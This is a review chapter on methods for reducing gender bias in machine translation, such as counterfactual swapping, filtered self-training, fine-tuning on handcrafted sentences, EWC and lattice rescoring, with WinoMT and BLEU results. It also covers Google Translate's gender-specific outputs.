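The factor ψ, which the model learns from annotated text, scores how well the tags of two linked words agree, given the type of link ℓ. The factor φ discourages unnecessary changes. It equals a constant α, greater than 1, if a word keeps its original tag, and 1 if the tag changes. For example, the article "el" is linked only to the noun. Leaving it masculine scores α times the ψ for a mismatch, and making it feminine scores the ψ for a match. If α is 3, the article changes whenever a match scores more than three times as high as a mismatch.

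Native speakers swapped 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand for comparison. Not counting the swapped nouns, the method produced the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, including the many words that should stay the same. Of the tags that needed to change, it found only 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew.

Zmigrod and colleagues then trained language models, rather than translation systems, on the augmented text. Gender stereotyping, measured by comparing the probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases, fell by a factor of 2.5 on average across four languages. In Spanish, swapping nouns without fixing the agreement made the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" more probable than either correct version of "the good engineer".

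The method has trouble when a sentence contains more than one noun for people. In "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), changing "ingeniero" to "ingeniera" may leave "escritor" masculine. Two nouns joined by "and" often refer to different people, and the model has no information about which nouns refer to the same person. Adding that information would create loops in the tree, and the algorithm could no longer compute exact probabilities. Some of these mistakes are acceptable in a single-language corpus, but a translation pair also needs the same person to change gender on both sides.

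### Letting the biased system translate the swapped sentences

Saunders and Byrne considered that problem too large to solve directly and tried a shortcut. They swapped the gendered words in the English half of their training pairs and had their existing, biased system translate the results. To separate the effect of swapping from that of machine translation, they fine-tuned the system on four datasets:

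- the original training pairs that contained a gendered English word (2.1 million for German, 1.1 million for Spanish and 21,400 for Hebrew);
- the same English sentences with the system's own translations;
- the gender-swapped English sentences with the system's own translations;
- a balanced set, which combined the first and third.

The table gives WinoMT accuracy and, in brackets, the number of masculine translations for each feminine one. The ideal ratio is 1.

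| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1% (3.4) | 49.6% (6.3) | 51.3% (2.2) |
| Original pairs | 60.7% (3.1) | 53.0% (4.0) | 53.6% (2.0) |
| Original English, machine-translated | 60.0% (3.9) | 51.6% (5.4) | 48.7% (3.0) |
| Swapped English, machine-translated | 63.0% (3.1) | 53.7% (4.0) | 48.1% (2.6) |
| Balanced set | 64.0% (2.7) | 52.8% (4.3) | 48.3% (2.7) |

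The balanced set raised accuracy by 3.9 points in German and 3.2 in Spanish, but lowered it by 3.0 in Hebrew. BLEU stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The Spanish gain may have little to do with swapping, since further training on the original pairs did slightly better.

Comparing the first two datasets shows that re-translation reintroduces the bias. Both contain the same English sentences, but replacing the human translations with the system's own made the output more masculine in all three languages.

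Suppose the system uses the feminine form for only 40% of the people called "she". When it translates the swapped sentences, 60% of the new training examples about women will have masculine translations. A network that learned this proportion would give the masculine form a probability of 0.6 after "she", and beam search would choose it nearly every time. The harm was probably greatest for Hebrew because its system was the weakest, with only 185,000 training pairs.

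### Swapping both sides by rule

In *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) applied Zmigrod and colleagues' method to the translations instead of re-translating. They had also tried re-translation, but it gave worse results.

The researchers kept only short training pairs whose English side had exactly one gendered pronoun and one job title. A script swapped the English pronoun, and a Markov random field identified the words to change in the translation. Dictionaries supplied most of the new articles and nouns because the inflection model often got these wrong. The final sets of original and swapped pairs were very small, with at most ten examples per job title.

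| Target language | Pairs used | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | ΔG, before | ΔG, after | ΔS, before | ΔS, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 413 | 55.8% | 77.2% | 18.3 | −4.4 | 17.9 | 16.9 |
| French | 1,019 | 53.5% | 70.6% | 10.3 | −7.6 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Italian | 1,041 | 41.2% | 57.3% | 32.2 | 4.4 | 16.9 | 8.2 |

BLEU fell by at most 0.3 points on any test set. In Spanish, training on 413 sentence pairs raised the score on WinoMT by 21 points, while Saunders and Byrne's balanced set of over two million pairs had raised it by 3. The two base systems differ, and the smaller set must have helped partly because its sentences, with one job title and one pronoun each, resemble WinoMT's. But a gap this large suggests that correct feminine translations matter far more than the quantity of swapped text.

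Some of the swapped pairs were still wrong. Swapping changed "he" to "she" in the English sentence "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing", but the French version became "Si la cliente n'aime pas la photographie, il ne paie rien", which still refers to the female client as "il" (he). The fine-tuned French systems learned to translate "she" as "il", which the original system didn't do. Naik and colleagues saw no such error in Spanish or Italian, probably because those languages usually omit subject pronouns.

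The systems also tended to give everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender. In "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car," the original French system translated both people as men. A system fine-tuned on the swapped pairs, a random sample of ordinary pairs and some handcrafted sentences translated both as women, but used "il" ("he") for "she". WinoMT counts this translation as correct because it checks only the driver's gender.

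### Equal numbers of men's and women's biographies

Costa-jussà and de Jorge (2020), in *Fine-tuning Neural Machine Translation on Gender-Balanced Datasets*, used real sentences instead. They extracted English-Spanish pairs from Wikipedia, about 27,000 from biographies of women and 47,000 from biographies of men, and discarded sentences from the men's biographies until the numbers were equal. They used the balanced set to fine-tune a system they had trained on two million pairs from the European Parliament.

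| System | BLEU | WinoMT accuracy | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament data only | 26.87 | 46.6% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| Both datasets from the start | 28.37 | 47.3% | 56.2% | 39.0% |
| Fine-tuned on biographies | 27.51 | 48.3% | 59.3% | 43.1% |
| Fine-tuned on both datasets | 28.68 | 49.8% | 66.3% | 44.5% |

Translation quality improved, perhaps because biographies contain vocabulary that parliamentary debates lack. Gender accuracy rose by at most 3.2 points, and almost all of that gain came from sentences that fit a stereotype. ΔS, the difference between the last two columns, grew from 9.2 to 21.8 points.

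One explanation is that the biographies are balanced by gender overall but not within each job. If most of the nurses in them are women and most of the engineers are men, the system still learns the stereotype. Costa-jussà and de Jorge name an equal distribution of professions as the next step. The original system's masculine default may also have hidden an existing stereotype, as seemed to happen when Gete and Etchegoyhen added context.

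### Keeping only translations with the right gender

A translation system's own output can be useful training data if the bad translations are removed. Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) call their version of this method gender-filtered self-training in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*.

1. Train an ordinary translation system.
2. From a large collection of English text, select sentences that have a feminine pronoun and no masculine words, and do the same for masculine ones.
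3. Translate them with the system.
4. Discard every translation of a feminine sentence that contains a grammatically masculine word, and vice versa.
5. Cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one, add both to the original data, and train a new system from scratch.

The filter is crude. For example, it rejected a correct German translation of "She had her share of sorrows..." because "Anteil" (share) is a masculine noun. For Hebrew, it kept only 29,000 of 1.8 million feminine sentences. When the researchers checked German samples by hand, they found that the filter had discarded more than nine in ten of the correct translations but had kept none with the wrong gender. They could accept these losses because English text is plentiful.

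As a control, they also trained systems on the same amount of randomly chosen English text, machine-translated without any filtering.

| Target language | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, random text | Accuracy, filtered text | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 75.5% | 78.7% | 85.4% | 41.7 | 41.8 |
| French | 66.2% | 65.0% | 71.0% | 40.5 | 40.2 |
| Hebrew | 47.5% | 46.9% | 48.6% | 23.4 | 23.8 |
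| Italian | 38.8% | 39.4% | 50.0% | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Russian | 34.1% | 33.3% | 39.0% | 25.7 | 26.6 |

Filtered text raised accuracy by 6.4 points on average and random text by only 0.3, so the benefit comes from selecting the sentences rather than adding more. Fluent speakers judged 100 translations per language, and the share they rated correct rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian. In Russian it went from 80% to 79%, so the 5-point rise in the automatic score may not reflect a real improvement.

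Adding only the feminine sentences worked almost as well as adding both groups, and left a smaller gap between men and women in every language except German, where the gap was already close to zero. Adding only masculine sentences changed accuracy very little. These results are consistent with the original data having too few feminine examples.

The method can only reuse translations that the first system already gets right. If that system always translates a female mechanic with a masculine form, the filter removes every such sentence and the new system learns nothing about female mechanics. Hebrew, which had one of the smallest training sets, gained just 1.1 points.

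### Balanced counts and unbalanced behaviour

The European Union's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI recommend removing bias from data before training. In *The practical ethics of bias reduction in machine translation*, Tomalin, Byrne and colleagues (2021) argue that this advice is impractical for translation. At five seconds a sentence, one person working without a break would need about five and a half years to correct their 17.2 million English-German sentence pairs. They instead tried three automatic methods, training a new system from scratch each time.

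| Training data | Pairs | BLEU | Accuracy | Masculine forms per feminine form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 million | 42.7 | 60.1% | 3.4 |
| Unbalanced sentences removed | 15.5 million | 38.2 | 47.9% | 7.1 |
| Sentences duplicated to balance the totals | 18.1 million | 40.4 | 62.0% | 3.0 |
| Swapped and re-translated sentences added | 18.6 million | 41.1 | 59.1% | 3.4 |

Keeping only training sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine English words doubled the masculine skew of the output. This balanced only the English side, so a phrase like "engineers say", which has no gendered word, stayed in the data with its masculine translation, "Ingenieure sagen", while many of the rare feminine German forms were removed. In a 5% sample of the original data, "doctor" corresponded to the masculine "Arzt" 853 times and to the feminine "Ärztin" 35 times, an imbalance that adjusting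 the number of English pronouns can do little to correct.

Tomalin and colleagues conclude that it is better to adapt a finished system with a small balanced dataset, such as the 388 sentences Saunders and Byrne wrote by hand. Their results are good evidence against balancing the English side, but not against correcting data in general. Iluz and colleagues studied how systems split job titles into tokens and found that the frequency of masculine and feminine titles in the training data significantly influences a system's bias. Choubey and colleagues also trained from scratch on altered data, and improved gender accuracy with almost no loss of BLEU. The important count seems to be how often feminine job titles appear in target-language sentences paired with English sentences about women.

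Even those counts don't show how a text describes people. The English sample contained "girl" 2,365 times and "boy" 820 times, but the words that most often modified "girl" included "naked" and "hot". *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* similarly objects that balanced fine-tuning ignores differences in how texts portray men and women.

Tomalin and colleagues also consider whether a corpus with few female engineers is biased if it accurately reflects a society with few female engineers. That question is fair for ambiguous sentences, but it doesn't apply when the source sentence refers to the engineer as "she", because the correct translation then doesn't depend on how many engineers are women.

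### Training sentences written by large language models

An LLM could in principle change every agreeing word while keeping track of which person each word refers to, which the earlier tools couldn't do. *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation* (2024) prompts an LLM with a few worked examples to rewrite a finished translation so that the people whose gender the source doesn't specify are all masculine or all feminine. In *FairQE* (2026), LLM agents write masculine, feminine and neutral versions of a translation, but to judge translation quality fairly, not to train a translator. The 2025 work on speech translation described earlier did train on LLM-corrected translations, matched to the speaker's gender.

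Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, had GPT-4 write new sentences instead of swapping genders in existing ones. People checked and edited its 3,436 English sentences, added 514 of their own, and corrected machine translations of the sentences into six genderless languages, including Finnish and Turkish. Zahraei and Emami then fine-tuned mBART-50, an encoder-decoder system, on 1,810 of the pairs and reworded versions of them to translate into English.

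The fine-tuned mBART-50 chose the right pronoun in 87.6% of the test sentences, compared with 35.4% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate. But the comparison favours mBART-50, because the reference translations use "one" when the source doesn't specify gender, as in "One is helpful and kind" after a sentence about a king and a queen. Few translators would write this, and only mBART-50 was trained to. GPT-4 did slightly better on sentences where the context does determine the pronoun. Fine-tuning also made mBART-50 worse at ordinary translation, lowering its BLEU score from 15 to 13 on a general test set.

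LLM-written data can also reintroduce bias in the same way as re-translation. *ConGA* (2026), a study of English-to-Italian translation, found that LLMs still default to the masculine, and warns that their output may end up in later training data and amplify the imbalance. LLM-written swaps therefore need their translations checked for gender, either by people, as in Zahraei and Emami's dataset, or by a filter like the one Choubey and colleagues used.

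## Fine-tuning on 388 handcrafted sentences

Saunders and Byrne also tried a much smaller dataset, which they wrote by hand. Their gender-swapped data had relied on translations by a biased system, but a set of only a few hundred sentences is small enough for a person to check that every feminine translation is correct.

The approach comes from domain adaptation. Developers often make a legal or medical translation system by training a general one a little longer on text from that field, which takes much less computation than training a new system from scratch. Saunders and Byrne treated text without gender bias as another small domain. As far as they knew, they were the first to reduce bias in NMT by fine-tuning a trained system. In their 2025 review, Savoldi and colleagues count nine papers that use fine-tuning on curated data.

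### One template and 194 job titles

Every sentence follows the template "The [PROFESSION] finished [his|her] work." The job titles come from the list that Prates and colleagues used to test Google Translate. Saunders and Byrne shortened it by merging specialised titles, such as "industrial engineer" and "locomotive engineer", into "engineer". This left 194 professions, each with a masculine and a feminine sentence, or 388 sentences in all. A machine translation system produced a first draft of the translations, and the researchers checked it by hand. A German pair looks like this:

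| English | German |
|---|---|
| The engineer finished his work. | Der Ingenieur beendete seine Arbeit. |
| The engineer finished her work. | Die Ingenieurin beendete ihre Arbeit. |

Each job appears once with each gender, so the set contains no stereotypes to learn. Only the pronoun indicates which form of the noun is correct.

WinoMT contains 86 of the 194 job titles, so a system could improve its score by learning the feminine forms of those words without getting better at following pronouns. To test for this, Saunders and Byrne made a control set without the shared professions. Removing these left 216 sentences, so they added others like "The tall woman finished her work" to bring the total back to 388. The control set excludes only exact English matches, so a synonym of a tested job title could remain, along with its German translation.

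### Higher gender accuracy and lower BLEU

Fine-tuning on the handcrafted sentences took minutes on a single graphics processor. Saunders and Byrne stopped one version early, when BLEU on a validation set had fallen by 5%. They trained another close to convergence, where further training hardly reduces errors on the handcrafted sentences.

| Fine-tuning data | German accuracy | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew BLEU |
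|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1% | 42.7 | 49.6% | 27.8 | 51.3% | 23.8 |
| No professions shared with WinoMT | 71.2% | 40.6 | 64.1% | 26.5 | 56.5% | 23.1 |
| All professions, stopped early | 78.3% | 40.8 | 68.6% | 26.7 | 65.7% | 22.9 |
| All professions, to convergence | 85.3% | 36.5 | 72.4% | 25.3 | 72.6% | 22.5 |

The early-stopped version gained 14 to 19 points of accuracy. The control set achieved 61% of that gain in German and 76% in Spanish, but only 36% in Hebrew. The Hebrew system had probably seen few feminine job titles before fine-tuning because its training set was small. Teaching it the missing words helps people in those jobs, but does less for people in jobs the list leaves out. Even so, the control set did better than every gender-swapped dataset in every language.

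The price was translation quality. The converged German system had the highest gender accuracy, but its BLEU score fell by 6.2 points.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns a new task can quickly lose its ability to do an old one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each training step changes the parameters to reduce errors on the new sentences, and the usual objective doesn't protect performance on the old ones. In *Investigating Catastrophic Forgetting During Continual Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Gu and Feng (2020) found that some parameters are important for both general and specialised translation, and that large changes to them cause the decline in general quality.

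In *Domain adapted machine translation*, Saunders and DeNeefe (2024) deliberately fine-tuned translation systems for too long on narrow kinds of text to see which words the systems would lose. They compared the systems' translations of ordinary news before and after fine-tuning. A German-English system fine-tuned on translations of the Koran replaced "week" with "month" and "England" with "United Kingdom". A system fine-tuned on medical text replaced "billion" with "million". The replacements always contained at least one word or word piece from the fine-tuning data, though not necessarily with the same meaning. For example, the Koran system wrote "web" for "Internet", although "web" in its fine-tuning data referred only to spiders' webs.

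Saunders and DeNeefe found that forgetting depended strongly on how much of the general vocabulary the new data covered. By that standard, the handcrafted set carries a very high risk of forgetting, because it contains little besides job titles and the words "the", "finished", "his", "her" and "work".

The simplest remedy is to train for fewer steps. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes this as an inherent trade-off between the new domain and the old one. In German, stopping early lowered gender accuracy by 7 points compared with training to convergence, but kept BLEU 4.3 points higher.

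Another option is to mix in some ordinary sentences. Naik and colleagues fine-tuned their own systems on the handcrafted set, both alone and combined with a random sample of the original training data (200 pairs for Spanish and 500 each for French and Italian). The BLEU scores below are averages over each language's test sets.

| Target language | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, handcrafted | Accuracy, with random pairs | BLEU, baseline | BLEU, handcrafted | BLEU, with random pairs |
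|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 55.8% | 76.8% | 75.9% | 36.4 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| French | 53.5% | 78.2% | 72.2% | 35.0 | 34.0 | 34.6 |
| Italian | 41.2% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 34.7 | 34.0 | 34.9 |

The random pairs recovered most or all of the lost BLEU, but lowered gender accuracy by about 1 point in Spanish and Italian and by 6 points in French. The experiment also shows that the handcrafted set works on systems that a different team built with much more training data.

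### Elastic weight consolidation

Saunders and Byrne tried two more elaborate remedies. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the training loss for changing parameters that matter to ordinary translation:

$$L'(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{B})^2$$

Here *L* is the ordinary loss on the handcrafted sentences, *θ_j* is the current value of parameter *j*, and *θ_j^B* is its value in the original, biased system. *F_j* estimates the importance of parameter *j* from how sensitive the original system's loss on its own training data is to changes in that parameter. The constant λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

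Suppose that changing either of two parameters by 0.5 would produce the feminine form of "engineer". If λ is 1 and *F* is 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, the penalty is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 for changing the first and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 for changing the second. Training will therefore mostly change the second parameter, which has little effect on ordinary translation.

Compared with early stopping alone, EWC lowered German accuracy by 4.1 points to 74.2% and recovered 1.4 points of BLEU, bringing it to 42.2. The tradeoff was better in Spanish (67.8% accuracy and 27.2 BLEU) and Hebrew (65.2% accuracy and 23.3 BLEU), where accuracy fell by less than a point.

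*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (Scholz, Thulke and colleagues, 2026) later showed that EWC protects some of an LLM's abilities much less than others. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small LLM, on a million Spanish-English pairs. Its average score on general tests such as mathematics and coding fell by 11.0 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by only 1.7 with EWC. However, EWC barely helped the model keep its ability to use masculine or feminine forms on request. Adding examples of that task to the training data raised accuracy from 17.8% to 77.9%, but such gains did not carry over to differently worded prompts. The researchers suggest that translation training constantly changes the parameters used for gender control, because both tasks involve the same kind of input, but hardly changes those used for mathematics. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not measure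 the changes to individual parameters.

### Lattice rescoring

The second remedy, which Saunders and Byrne call lattice rescoring, limits what the fine-tuned system can change by using it together with the original system.

1. The original system translates the sentence. For "the doctor", suppose it produces "der Arzt".
2. A script looks up each word's other gendered forms and builds a lattice, a compact network of all the possible combinations. Here the lattice contains "der Arzt", "die Ärztin" and the ungrammatical "der Ärztin" and "die Arzt".
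3. The fine-tuned system reads the English sentence and searches for the most probable translation in the lattice. If a later "she" refers to the doctor, it should choose "die Ärztin".

In symbols, let *y_B* be the original translation, *P(y_B)* the set of its gendered variants, and *p_DB* the probability that the fine-tuned ("debiased") system assigns to a translation *y* of the source *x*. The output is

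$$y_{LR} = \underset{y \in P(y_B)}{\arg\max}\; p_{DB}(y \mid x)$$

The fine-tuned system can no longer replace "billion" with "million", because the lattice doesn't contain that option. The damage to its general vocabulary therefore matters much less, and even the system trained to convergence becomes usable.

| Method | German accuracy | German BLEU | Spanish accuracy | Spanish BLEU | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew BLEU |
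|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.1% | 42.7 | 49.6% | 27.8 | 51.3% | 23.8 |
| EWC | 74.2% | 42.2 | 67.8% | 27.2 | 65.2% | 23.3 |
| Rescoring with the early-stopped system | 74.5% | 42.7 | 64.2% | 27.8 | 58.4% | 23.9 |
| Rescoring with the converged system | 81.7% | 42.5 | 68.4% | 27.7 | 63.8% | 23.6 |

Rescoring with the converged system kept 86% of that system's accuracy gain in German and 82% in Spanish, and lost at most 0.2 BLEU. In Hebrew it kept only 59%, and EWC was slightly more accurate. Saunders and Byrne attribute this to their weak Hebrew baseline. Rescoring can't correct the gender of a job title if the first translation doesn't contain the right job title in either gender.

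The method requires a list of gendered word forms for the target language and a second pass through another network for every sentence, but it needs no access to the original system, only to its translations.

### Correcting commercial translations from outside

That made it possible to correct translations from companies that don't share their models. Saunders and Byrne took the WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial systems, built lattices from them, and rescored the lattices with their own converged system. The table gives gender accuracy before and after rescoring.

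| System | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Translator | 74.1% → 82.0% | 47.3% → 65.8% | 48.1% → 63.9% |
| Google Translate | 59.4% → 80.0% | 53.1% → 68.9% | 53.7% → 64.6% |
| Amazon Translate | 62.4% → 81.8% | 59.4% → 71.1% | 50.5% → 62.8% |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6% → 78.4% | 45.6% → 66.0% | 46.6% → 62.5% |

All twelve results improved by 8 to 30 points. In German, the gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 25.5 points to 3.6, so final accuracy depends mainly on the rescoring system and its list of word forms. Microsoft's German ΔS, the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, fell from 30.2 to 4.0.

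These translations date from 2019, and the experiment measured only gender. The lattice should limit any other damage, as it did for the researchers' own systems, but they didn't report BLEU scores for the corrected commercial translations.

### Finding better translations in the original system

Lattice rescoring still needs a fine-tuned system to choose among the candidate translations. In *First the Worst*, Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021) asked whether the original system could produce correctly gendered translations without fine-tuning. Beam search normally returns only the most probable translation, but a correctly gendered one may be among the lower-ranked candidates.

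The ordinary list of best translations often has little variety in gender. For "The broker called the client because she had new stocks to recommend", the four best German translations all used the masculine "Der Makler" for the broker and differed mainly in the word for the client. So the researchers built a lattice of gendered variants from the best translation, as before, and had the original system rank them. The new list of four included the feminine "Die Maklerin".

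A separate program then chose one translation from the list. It used RoBERTa to work out whom the English pronoun referred to, found that person in each translation, and picked the translation in which the most words for that person had the right gender. It broke ties by taking the most probable translation. In the table below, "reranked" refers to this selection step, and every row except the first uses a beam size of 20.

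| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, beam size 4 | 60.1% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Original system, ordinary list reranked | 72.9% | 60.2% | 57.8% |
| Original system, gendered variants reranked | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| Lattice rescoring with the fine-tuned system | 79.6% | 62.1% | 52.8% |
| Lattice rescoring with the fine-tuned system, reranked | 83.6% | 73.9% | 62.9% |

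The original system with gendered variants did better than lattice rescoring in all three languages, and BLEU fell by at most 0.1 points from the baseline. Many of the original system's gender errors were therefore ranking errors, since it could already produce the right form when it had a list of variants to choose from. With reranking, fine-tuning on the handcrafted sentences added 10 points in Spanish, but only 2 in German and almost nothing in Hebrew.

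This result depends on RoBERTa, which may resolve pronouns less well in ordinary text. Using the correct labels from WinoMT instead raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. The method can also use information from outside the sentence. If an earlier sentence shows that a politician called Calderon is a woman, the method can choose a German translation with the feminine "die" for "who", even though the English sentence has no gendered pronoun.

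### The argument for correcting the system instead of its data

Tomalin and colleagues used the handcrafted set to argue that developers should reduce bias after training. With EWC, relative to the German baseline, accuracy rose by 23.5% and BLEU fell by 1.2%. The most accurate of their three automatic ways of balancing the training data raised accuracy by 3.2% and lowered BLEU by 5.4%. Fine-tuning also took less than a minute, while retraining took hours or days. Saunders and Byrne add that it protects privacy, because nobody has to inspect the original data. (That advantage is clearest for lattice rescoring, since EWC needs samples of the original data to estimate which parameters matter.)

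Developers added the handcrafted data after training, and people had checked its translations, while the balanced datasets relied on automatic methods. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of translation quality. The results of Naik and colleagues and Choubey and colleagues, described in the previous section, suggest that correct feminine translations matter a great deal whether developers add them during or after training. The practical case for fine-tuning is stronger, because people can feasibly correct 388 sentences but not 17 million.

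Tomalin and colleagues also defend the aim of making a translation system less biased than the society that produced its data. They compare such a system to a speed camera, which can't stop anyone from speeding but may still influence how people drive. They concede there is little evidence that less sexist technology would make people less sexist, but their case for fine-tuning over data balancing doesn't depend on such an effect.

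### How much of the gain carries over to other text

Like WinoMT's test sentences, the handcrafted sentences are short English sentences with a job title and a pronoun. A system could learn to handle that pattern without improving much elsewhere. The control set shows that memorising job titles doesn't explain the whole improvement, but its sentences have the same structure.

Lee and colleagues ran a better check by fine-tuning SMaLL-100, a multilingual system, on the German handcrafted set and testing it on both WinoMT and the more natural Wikipedia sentences of MT-GenEval. On MT-GenEval they used a strict score, which requires a translation to contain words specific to the correct gender and none specific to the wrong one.

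| SMaLL-100, English to German | WinoMT | MT-GenEval (strict) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 57.4% | 54.7% | 36.0 |
| Handcrafted set | 78.0% | 58.7% | 35.8 |
| Contrastive method | 84.7% | 67.7% | 36.0 |

Fine-tuning on the handcrafted set raised the score by 20.6 points on WinoMT but only 4.0 on MT-GenEval. Some gap is expected, because MT-GenEval's strict score also rejects correct translations that use different words. But Lee and colleagues' own contrastive method, which trains on ordinary sentences, gained 13.0 points on MT-GenEval. Much of the handcrafted set's gain on WinoMT therefore seems to be specific to sentences of that type.

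The size of the gain on WinoMT is also uncertain. When Saunders and colleagues repeated lattice rescoring in 2021, Hebrew accuracy was about 53%, compared with 56% to 64% for the three fine-tuned systems in the original paper. They suggest that different training settings or updates to WinoMT may explain the difference. The Hebrew baseline was also lower, but the gain still shrank to less than 6 points, while the German result was much closer to the original.

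### Stereotypes and possible overcorrection

The improvement from the handcrafted set is consistent across languages for accuracy and ΔG but not for ΔS, although Saunders and Byrne describe it as consistent across all metrics and languages.

| Method | German ΔG | Spanish ΔG | Hebrew ΔG | German ΔS | Spanish ΔS | Hebrew ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.6 | 36.7 | 15.1 | 13.4 | 2.0 | 26.4 |
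| Stopped early | −0.7 | 5.2 | −3.3 | 6.5 | −8.7 | 20.2 |
| To convergence | −3.2 | 0.8 | −4.2 | 6.3 | −3.9 | 21.0 |
| EWC | 2.2 | 5.8 | −0.4 | 8.4 | −8.2 | 25.3 |
| Rescoring with the converged system | −2.4 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | −8.0 | 12.9 |

In Hebrew, the gap between men and women nearly closed, but the systems still did much better when a job matched the stereotype. With EWC, ΔS hardly changed. Rescoring halved it, though three of the four commercial systems still had a Hebrew ΔS above 20 after rescoring. In Spanish, ΔS became negative, which means the fine-tuned systems did better on sentences that contradict a stereotype. The baseline's ΔS of 2.0 was misleadingly low because that system translated almost everyone as masculine, but this doesn't explain why the later scores are negative.

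A negative ΔG looks like overcorrection, with the system now favouring feminine forms. Choubey and colleagues point out that it can have another cause. WinoMT includes 240 people of neutral gender, and a system that makes them all masculine lowers its masculine precision. Consider a system that translates every man and woman correctly and does this to the neutral sentences. Its feminine F1 is 100, but its masculine F1 is

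$$\frac{2 \times 1826}{1826 + 2066} \approx 93.8\%$$

so ΔG is −6.2, although the system's only bias is towards the masculine. Choubey and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the difference in recall, which leaves the neutral sentences out.

The ratio of masculine to feminine translations helps tell the two cases apart. The perfect system in this example would have a ratio of about 1.1. The converged German system had a ratio of 0.9, so it overcorrected slightly. After rescoring, the ratio was 1.1, so the ΔG of −2.4 probably comes from the neutral sentences. The clearest overcorrection is in the Hebrew control without shared professions, which had a ratio of 0.8 and a ΔG of −6.2.

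### Sentences with two people or no pronoun

The template contains only one person, so a system can fit it perfectly by giving every job title the pronoun's gender. Saunders and colleagues found in 2020 that their systems largely did this, even with lattice rescoring. Naik and colleagues saw the same pattern in Spanish, French and Italian, and suspect that their systems reacted to the presence of a pronoun without identifying whom it referred to.

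The template also always includes "his" or "her", so it provides no examples of sentences that have neither. Saunders and Byrne limit their work to sentences that make the person's gender clear, and expect "The doctor had been busy" to be translated with the masculine form by convention. Even a system that used masculine and feminine forms equally often for such sentences would be wrong about half of the men and half of the women. But the lattice for the doctor sentence contains both "Der Arzt" and "Die Ärztin", so a translation program could show the user both instead of choosing one.

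## Rewriting the output and showing more than one translation

When a sentence gives no clue to a person's gender, a translation program can show both forms and let the user choose. Google Translate began doing this for some queries in December 2018. Before that, it used "he" when translating the Turkish for "he/she is a doctor" and "she" for "he/she is a nurse".

### Google's first method

Google Translate offered gender-specific translations of single English words into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, which only required adding genders to its dictionary (Johnson, 2018, *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*). For whole sentences, it offered them only from Turkish into English, using three steps.

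1. A classifier judges whether the Turkish leaves the person's gender open. A list of neutral pronouns wouldn't be enough, because Turkish often omits the pronoun. "Biliyor mu?" can mean either "Does he know?" or "Does she know?"
2. If the gender is open, the translation system receives the query three times: with a feminine tag, with a masculine tag and with no tag.
3. A filter compares the results. The user sees both gendered translations only if each has the right gender and the two are otherwise identical. If not, the user sees the untagged translation.

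The tags resemble the speaker tags that Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way used, except that they specify the gender wanted in the translation. The system produced the requested gender 99% of the time, but the filter rejected many of the results. Because the system generated the two translations separately, one might contain "really" and the other "actually". Even that small difference made the filter reject the pair, so the user saw only one version.

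As a result, Google showed both translations for only about 60% of the eligible queries. It estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous, so roughly 6% of all Turkish queries would have received two translations.

Vanmassenhove told Slator, a news site for the translation industry, that the narrow language coverage left many stereotypes in place. In French and Spanish, "I am a nurse" was still translated in the feminine and "I am a surgeon" in the masculine. In Spanish, "I am beautiful" was masculine, but "I am a beautiful surgeon" was feminine.

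### Translating once and rewriting the result

Google replaced the Turkish system in April 2020 for two reasons, according to Johnson (2020) in *A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate*. The system produced the feminine and masculine translations separately, and as a result it failed to show both for up to 40% of eligible queries. Each new source language also needed its own classifier, which took a lot of data to build.

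1. The system translates the query once, as usual.
2. A check looks for places where a neutral source phrase has become gendered in English.
3. If there are any, a second network, the rewriter, changes the English to the other gender.
4. A final check confirms that the two versions differ only in gender.

Since the second version is an edited copy of the first, "really" normally stays "really".

The rewriter's training data came from English text alone. A script swapped the pronouns in each sentence, and where a pronoun such as "her" had two possible replacements, a language model picked the more probable sentence. Google trained the rewriter on pairs of original and swapped sentences in both directions, and it produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

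To compare the two methods, Google measured how often a system chose a gender that the source didn't specify. If *b* is that share, then

$$\text{bias reduction} = 1 - \frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{old}}}$$

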